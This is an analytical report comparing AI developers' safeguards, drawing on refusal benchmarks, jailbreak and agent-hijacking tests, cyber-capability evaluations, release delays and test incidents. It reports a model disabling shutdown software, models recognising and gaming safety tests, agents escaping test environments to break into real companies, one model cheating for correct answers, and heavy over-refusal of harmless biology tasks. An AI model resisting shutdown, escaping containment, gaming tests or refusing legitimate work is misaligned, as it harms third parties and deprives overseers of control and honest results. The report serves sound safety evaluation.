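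Among the models that gave usable replies, DeepSeek's had the highest refusal rate on the bare questions, at 12 percent, compared with 7 percent for GPT-4o and 5 percent for Qwen. DeepSeek built this model by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which refused under 1 percent of the same questions, so DeepSeek's training probably added the refusals. All seven models tested are now old. The test also measures only refusals, so Qwen's low rate doesn't rule out slanted answers.

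### Chemical and biological requests

A model's political refusals are a poor guide to whether it would help someone make a weapon. Researchers from several universities and Anthropic's fellowship programme tested Kimi K2.5 on both subjects and compared it with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Clark (2026) summarises the study in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Kimi had similar abilities in fields where knowledge can serve both research and weapons, but it refused "significantly fewer" requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It refused more questions about Chinese politics than the two American models, though fewer than DeepSeek V3.2.

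Clark objects that the study had no matching test on sensitive Western politics. Frank's twin prompts include such a test, but for other models. Even so, one would expect more caution about politics and less about weapons if a developer trained mainly for the Chinese registration tests, though one model isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

RefusalBench covers a wider range of models, but only for biology. Weidener and colleagues sent each model the 15 dangerous requests five times, for a total of 75 requests per model. They have kept the wording of the requests private.

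| Model | Dangerous requests refused (percent) |
|---|---|
| Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | 89 |
| GLM-5 | 73 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 11 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 | 1 |

On average, the six Chinese models refused 52 percent and the 12 American ones 71 percent. But four of the 12 are Claude models, and without them the American average is 56 percent. The differences within each country are much larger, and even a single company's models can be at opposite ends of the table. OpenAI's main model refused everything, while its small, cheap one refused about a tenth.

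Kimi K2.6's perfect score is less impressive once harmless requests are included. The main part of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* consists of 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording. The versions differ in whether the protein comes from a harmless human source, a serious pathogen, or an organism or toxin in the highest risk group. A well-trained model should refuse more as the risk rises. In the online results, Kimi K2.6 refused 91 percent of the harmless versions, while Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent. Both models refuse the dangerous requests, but a biologist could hardly use Kimi for this work.

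Weidener and colleagues report that a developer's country doesn't predict refusal. But their statistical test used only the harmless versions, so it measures over-refusal, not refusal of the dangerous requests in the table. It also compared only six Chinese models with a somewhat larger American group, too small a sample to detect anything but a very large difference.

Every Claude refusal of a dangerous request came from the company's content filter rather than the model itself, and an open-weight release would not include that filter. Refusal rates also depend on the general instructions that accompany a question. When the researchers tried four other versions of these instructions on a smaller set of prompts, refusal rates changed by at most 7 points for the Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon models they tested. For such models, a refusal rate measured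 in one set-up may be far off in another.

DeepSeek's newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does much better on direct requests. In *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, it declined every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards almost every time.

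## Whether safeguards hold under attack

A refusal rate measures how often a model turns down plain requests. People determined to get help with a weapon or a break-in will respond to a refusal by rewording the request, looking for a jailbreak online or trying another model. Testers therefore also try to break the safeguards, and a model that does well on plain requests can do badly under attack, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*. One of the successful jailbreaks had already been posted on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

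No developer has unbeatable safeguards. Skilled attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), even though defences improved that year. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found weaknesses in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the expert effort needed to find them differed 40-fold between models. The useful measure is therefore how much time, skill or money an attack takes, because a safeguard that takes a week to bypass will deter many people who would get past a ten-minute obstacle.

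### CAISI's five reports

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and August 2026. Only three of them covered safeguards.

| Published | Chinese models | American comparison models | Subjects tested | Result on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Far weaker than the American models |
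| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Ability, censorship | Not tested |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ability, cost | Not tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 and several Claude models | Ability, hijacking, jailbreaks, harmful requests | Mixed |
| July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Hacking ability | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

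The first report found the widest gap. CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives similar ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

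CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1 tried to pass on two-step login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, according to Ticong.

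These DeepSeek models are now more than a year old, and CAISI didn't repeat the safeguard tests in its next two reports. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it measured censorship in four languages but not whether the model would help a criminal. It found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

CAISI's fourth report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is the most informative about safeguards. Testers wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. They sent the requests as written, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and a vague answer is of little use to an attacker even if it counts as a failure to refuse.

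GLM-5.2 also did well against hijacking. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did worse in two other areas. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, even though each task could run to 300 steps. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with an attack when nothing in the request is openly malicious. This is a serious gap, because attackers have no reason to reveal their motives. The tests used only 30 requests and ten tasks, which is too few to show small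 differences between models.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American institutes reported how the model could help a hacker. Theirs was the only report of the five to appear before anyone could download the model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far AI models got in attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven.

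ExploitBench has 41 tasks that use known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route through it.

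The evaluation is good evidence about Kimi K3, but it doesn't compare the safeguards of Chinese and American models. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to see their full abilities, so the results don't show how often the public versions would have refused. The results also describe Kimi K3 as it was in July, and by late October Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi had curbed help with cyberattacks.

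### CAISI's interests

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, and its duties include assessing "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Politics can also affect when results appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive.

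Even so, several details suggest that the testing itself was fair. CAISI committed to its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it couldn't pick only those on which the model did badly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests. In its verdict on GLM-5.2, it gave Z.ai credit that an agency interested only in producing propaganda would have left out.

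CAISI keeps its main safeguard tests private. This stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents Chinese laboratories from rerunning the tests and disputing their scores. China's own state-backed testing isn't much help as a check, because CAICT anonymised most of the results when it tested 15 Chinese models, according to ChinAI.

### A check from Beijing

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across 15 leading developers in China and the West. Concordia has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models.

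The platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and avoids deceiving people. Its risk index rises with capability and falls with safety. If two models refuse equally often but one knows much more about viruses, that one has the higher biological risk. A developer who makes a model more capable must also improve its safeguards to keep the index level. A careless developer with a weak model can get a lower risk index than a careful developer with a strong one, so the safety score is more useful for comparing how careful developers are.

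In the platform's first results, from late 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The risk of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose and then fell in three of those areas. Tencent's models became much riskier in biology, and xAI's in loss of control. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, 40 percent of models scored above 80 out of 100, but only OpenAI's and Anthropic's did so consistently.

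So a Beijing organisation and an American agency both found that the best-defended models were American. Their agreement is more convincing than either result alone because their political incentives differ. But xAI's results don't fit a simple division between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones.

Concordia AI found that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This may be partly because developers have years of practice training models to refuse harmful requests, whereas long tasks with little supervision are newer.

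Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These indices also rise when models become more capable, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models' safeguards had got worse. It also doesn't mean that a disaster had become several times more likely.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 34 evaluations of its behavior as an agent. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But after a warning that shutdown was near, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In a separate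 long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told to leave that program alone.

The 39 percent is close to the 40 percent that Concordia AI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro without guardrails. Fangcun tested independently, taking no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The drop to 2 percent suggests that a clear instruction can prevent most of this behaviour, but the user has to think to give one.

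### The spread among Western models

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) measured safeguards by how much money an attacker would need to get past them. Researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed American models under identical conditions. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking. They then calculated what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find one.

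| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas; $24 for hacking alone |

The most resistant models thus cost at least 240 times as much to attack as the least resistant. All four are closed models from wealthy companies in the same country, so neither nationality nor openness can explain the difference. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. Every weakness it found was to a known type of attack that other developers were already using defences against.

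The dollar figures measure how hard it is for an attacker making little effort to find a successful attack with FAR.AI's tools. An expert could find far more, about ten times as many for some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model that withstood the others could still fail against those.

The leaderboard included no Chinese models, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no comparable cost figure. One attack in *Security Stress Test* took an attacker about 150 minutes, but that time can't be compared directly with the cost of an automated search. Running the same search on V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would show whether they rank near Grok or well below it.

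### What open weights change

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals, so they don't need jailbreak prompts to misuse it. CAISI therefore describes its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

The developer also can't monitor downloaded copies or repair them. If DeepSeek trains its next model to resist the jailbreak that worked on both V3.2 and V4-Pro, everyone who has already downloaded V4-Pro will still have the vulnerable version.

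These limits matter more as open models improve. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall connects the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models with the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. American companies' filters don't restrict a model that an attacker can run without them.

Hosting companies and independent testing reduce the danger somewhat. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so many people will use them through hosting companies, which can add filters and watch for abuse. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Legal terms can influence a hosting company with a business to protect, but probably not criminals who run the model on their own machines. Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, without relying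 on Z.ai for access.

### Country or openness

Much of the measured gap between Chinese and American models may come from how testers set them up. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on. It ran the Chinese models from their weights without extra filters, because that is how people would run them privately. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API might give different results, especially on safeguards.

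In RefusalBench, every Claude refusal of a dangerous biology request came from Anthropic's filter, so a comparison between Claude with its filter and GLM without one partly measures the filter. CAISI's choice is reasonable for finding out what an attacker can obtain, but less suitable for judging which company trains its models more carefully.

To separate the effect of nationality from that of openness, testers would need to run the same attacks on open and closed models from both countries, with and without each developer's filters. CAISI could do much of this already. It measured the abilities of the leading American models using versions without their outer filters, and it could try its jailbreaks on those versions too. It could also test Chinese models through their developers' APIs. The American open-weight models would include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron, and the closed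 Chinese models would include Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and ByteDance's Doubao.

CAISI's first report provides part of this comparison because it included gpt-oss among the American models. If gpt-oss took the jailbreak test, it fell within Ticong's range of 5 to 12 percent, so it held up about as well as the closed models and far better than DeepSeek's. In that case, openness can't explain the 2025 gap, because the weights of gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models had all been published.

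Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude with three open-weight models on well-known safety tests. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and a Kimi model scored within 1.4 points of Claude, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost 15 points below Nemotron. But most of the models had nearly perfect scores for refusing harmful requests and resisting stock jailbreaks, so these tests no longer separate good defences from excellent ones. On F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which rate resistance to common attacks, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scored 92.3 out of 100, between Claude Opus 5 at 93.1 and GPT-6 Luna at 89.2. Ubicloud and F5 both have commercial interests in this field. Attacks adapted to a particular model are also more dangerous than common ones.

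There is less evidence about closed Chinese models. Doubao's perfect score against the jailbreaks in ELBench suggests that a Chinese company can build strong safeguards when it keeps control of the model. But openness doesn't seem to fully explain weak safeguards, because FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek's V4-Pro worked even through the official API, where the company could have used filters.

Openness therefore probably accounts for part of the gap in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, but nobody has measured how much. Differences between companies seem at least as important, since DeepSeek did badly in almost every comparison while Kimi, Qwen and GLM each did well in at least one. Developers choose to publish their weights, so openness doesn't excuse weak protection when judging how much danger a release creates. But the effects of open weights aren't evidence that Chinese companies are careless because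 they are Chinese, since an American company that published its weights would face the same limits.

### When models recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research reported that this assumption had become weaker for Chinese models. Their ability to recognise safety tests had risen within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) also names Kimi K2.6 as an example.

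A model that recognises a test may behave better because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar tests, or worse because disabling a shutdown program does no harm in a made-up scenario. Fangcun noticed that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise the tests, so Fangcun's shutdown results for that model are open to the same doubt as Concordia AI's.

Results on jailbreaks are more robust, at least when a model fails. If it gives correct instructions for an attack, those instructions will work whether or not the model recognized the exchange as a test. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the same model might comply when the request looks like ordinary work. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may not have refused the exploit tasks partly because they recognized them as tests, since the tasks are partly training exercises and can look like them. That wouldn't make the models much safer, because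 an attacker can also make a real attack look like an exercise.

The change also affects comparisons over time and between countries. If Chinese models rarely recognised tests in 2025 while American ones often did, some American scores from that year may have been inflated relative to Chinese ones. That bias should have shrunk as Chinese models caught up at recognising tests. But some of the improvement that Concordia AI and Fangcun have since measured in Chinese models could come from this ability rather than from better safeguards.

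## What developers do when safety delays a release

Outside testers can show that a model's safeguards are weak, but only the developer can decide to delay its release. A delay gives rivals time and may drive away customers, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than a policy the company can publish without giving anything up.

Companies also hold models back for reasons unrelated to safety. A delay counts here as a safety decision if the developer names a danger, gives something up because of it, and uses the time to change the model or its protection. Keeping weights private to sell access is a commercial decision, and obeying a government is a political one. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that in 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after Amazon researchers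 got past Fable's safeguards, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. These limits are evidence that the government was cautious, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI was.

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 in order. It includes Kimi K3 for comparison, since its weights also came out after the model did.

| Developer and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
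|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Nine weeks, until a safeguarded model of the same class | Skill at building cyberattacks |
| Moonshot, July | Weights of Kimi K3 | 11 days | No safety reason known |
| Z.ai, August | Weights of GLM-5.3 | 14 days | Hacking ability; safeguards needed work |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
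| Moonshot, October | Part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | Permanently | Not to push hacking ability further with open weights |
| Anthropic, November | Main training run of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

### Z.ai and GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The scores below are self-reported by Z.ai. Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared them with the scores of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations.

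| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks (percent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It completed more than three times as many attacks as GLM-5.2, even though Z.ai built both on the same base model and changed only the later stages of training.

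Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because of a danger that its own training choices had increased. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, so the danger can't have been a complete surprise. But the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities then grew more than Z.ai had intended.

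Z.ai said that selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, and that the weights would follow in about two weeks. Meanwhile it would strengthen the filters that screen risky requests, the monitoring of the model's work, and the model's training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the released weights. Z.ai also planned a "trusted access" programme, which reserves the most sensitive functions for verified users of its own service. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights once they were public.

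ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firm Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among Z.ai's partners, and reports 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. These results are useful to defenders and show what the model can do, but not whether it would refuse to do the same for a criminal. The model card lists 16 benchmarks, three of them about hacking, but no refusal rates or jailbreak results, so it doesn't show this either. The partners may have tested the safeguards without publishing what they found.

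The delay also applied only to the weights. Knight (2026) reports in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* that Z.ai limited the model to trusted partners in the first days. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the weights were, lists the model as available to Z.ai's subscribers and API customers. If so, Z.ai could earn money from it for part of the delay, and customers who wanted the model had no other supplier.

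*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights came out on 28 August under a licence close to the permissive MIT licence, with one added condition. A company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $10 billion a year, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition could make very large cloud companies more careful, but it doesn't apply to smaller hosts, and criminals will ignore it.

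A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, didn't go through the same staged release. Users of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, had been trying it under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Z.ai published its weights on 27 August, a day before those of the large model, under a plain MIT licence. Anthropic later used Flash to build a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 in API fees, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). If the delay was meant to keep attack skills out of careless hands until the safeguards were ready, Flash needed the same staged release.

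### What the two weeks achieved

A month after the release, Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Versions of the model without safeguards were already circulating online. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

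Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers distrust open models. Comparing an open model with a closed one protected by filters also favours the closed one. But the US government's testers at CAISI also found strong hacking ability when they assessed GLM-5.3 in September. In October the security company Irregular reported that the model had succeeded in some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, had broken instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

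Nobody has published results from before the two-week delay, so this evidence doesn't show how much the delay improved the safeguards. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what it achieved. In the later tests, however, whatever Z.ai added was easy to get round.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. That is some evidence against the direst predictions of harm from the release, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

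Hardware requirements may have limited misuse, because even the most compressed copy of the large model takes up 217 gigabytes. Cornelißen argues that anyone with a machine big enough for it could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead. But the two aren't equivalent for attackers, because a company can monitor its customers and cut them off.

### Moonshot's two releases

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. The gap was three days shorter than Z.ai's, but Moonshot isn't known to have given a safety reason for it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

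During the gap, the British and American institutes reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot kept its release date. A company that saw the gap as a safety check might have waited. Moonshot may have judged the risk acceptable because K3 was well behind the best closed models, but it isn't known to have explained its reasoning.

TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain size to carry Moonshot's branding. These terms look mainly commercial, whereas Z.ai's condition is explicitly about security.

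In October, Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about hacking from the training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It was still better at hacking than Kimi K3.

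Moonshot can't enforce limits on how people use downloaded copies, but this protection stays with the weights. An attacker can restore abilities a model already has by removing its refusals, but doing so doesn't supply knowledge the model never acquired. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model that knowledge, so the measure makes misuse harder but not impossible.

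Moonshot also gave up something it could have advertised, and published the comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank and unusual for a model launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out, which Moonshot had promised by 4 November. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like the tiers in DeepSeek's policy, that limit rises whenever someone else releases a model that is better at hacking.

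### Restrictions and pauses in America

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only selected organisations could use it, through Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in important software. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, whereas Z.ai's restriction on full hacking ability ended when it released the weights.

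Outside evidence suggests the danger was real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting security flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helps in practice with discovering them.

The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after the Mythos announcement, so the head start lasted a little under five months. That fits the lag of four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But users are protected from a flaw only once they install a patch, and Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months.

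OpenAI twice paused work inside the company. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before staff can use a model and another before the public can. OpenAI named the failure and described specific changes, but outsiders have to take its word for most of them.

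Anthropic's delay in November was longer, and no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training run of its next model until January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause is stricter in form because it depends on a result rather than a date.

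The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay. A company can therefore give up a good deal by pausing and hardly slow the technology. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to secure its own systems, and it is evidence about Anthropic's conduct either way.

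### When tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026, models from four American developers broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their ExploitGym test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Both companies discussed the incident publicly, and Hugging Face said it had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping. This gave Z.ai a good argument for open models with strong security skills.

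Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both the configuration error and the models, which it found had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

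Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. OpenAI's new controls are the most concrete of the changes that followed the summer's incidents, although they came only after the further lapse in September.

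The best-known Chinese case is milder. In August the American firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment, which Frontier had built with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model didn't try to break into other companies' sites, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Moonshot didn't immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Frontier ran the test, so Moonshot had no incident of its own to disclose. Moonshot's conduct is more fairly judged by its response to the finding, which may have included the October curbs on K3.1 Pro.

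OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* lists earlier escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute, and none at a Chinese developer. Chinese companies may have disclosed incidents that English-language coverage missed. If they have disclosed fewer, the possible explanations lead to quite different conclusions about safety.

Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents. Their models have been weaker at carrying out complete attacks, so they would be less likely to break into a well-defended company even if a test environment leaked.

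Or they may run fewer tests of this kind. A company that never tests an agent on a simulated network can't have one escape from it, so a clean record could result from neglect. This can't be the whole explanation for Z.ai, which ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, the same set of tests that OpenAI's agents escaped from. According to Z.ai's model card, the company let the model reach only a short list of essential websites, to prevent cheating. This made escape harder but still possible, because the list included a public software repository, the kind of site to which Mythos 5 uploaded its package.

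The remaining explanation is that Chinese companies report less. California requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, and if an American company's model breaks into another American company, the victim will probably notice and talk about it. Chinese developers have political reasons to keep AI risks confidential. But not all of them handle failures badly, as the AI Safety Index's reviewers found with Alibaba.

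Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many hacking tests each company ran and how it contained them. Until companies publish that, the number of incidents listed for a company is not evidence of how careful it is. OpenAI and Anthropic look worse than silent companies partly because they disclosed what went wrong.

### Why Z.ai waited

Wagner read the delay as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. He described Z.ai's plan as a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", and Z.ai's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about widening access responsibly. Later events support the idea that norms are converging. Moonshot trimmed K3.1 Pro in October, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in stages in November, and DeepSeek published conditions for withholding weights in December. Several companies have now publicly accepted that a model's abilities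 can be a reason to withhold its weights, which is harder to dismiss as a stunt than a single delay.

State pressure may also have contributed. China's Ministry of Commerce had already discussed limits on foreign access with the company. But the draft export controls on AI hacking tools came out in October, two months after Z.ai's delay, so they can't have caused it directly. They came out only a week before Moonshot's announcement, but filtering training data and retraining a large model takes longer than that, so Moonshot must have started earlier, perhaps because it knew the controls were coming. Pressure may also have come from Washington. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and a Chinese company with American customers had reason to look responsible.

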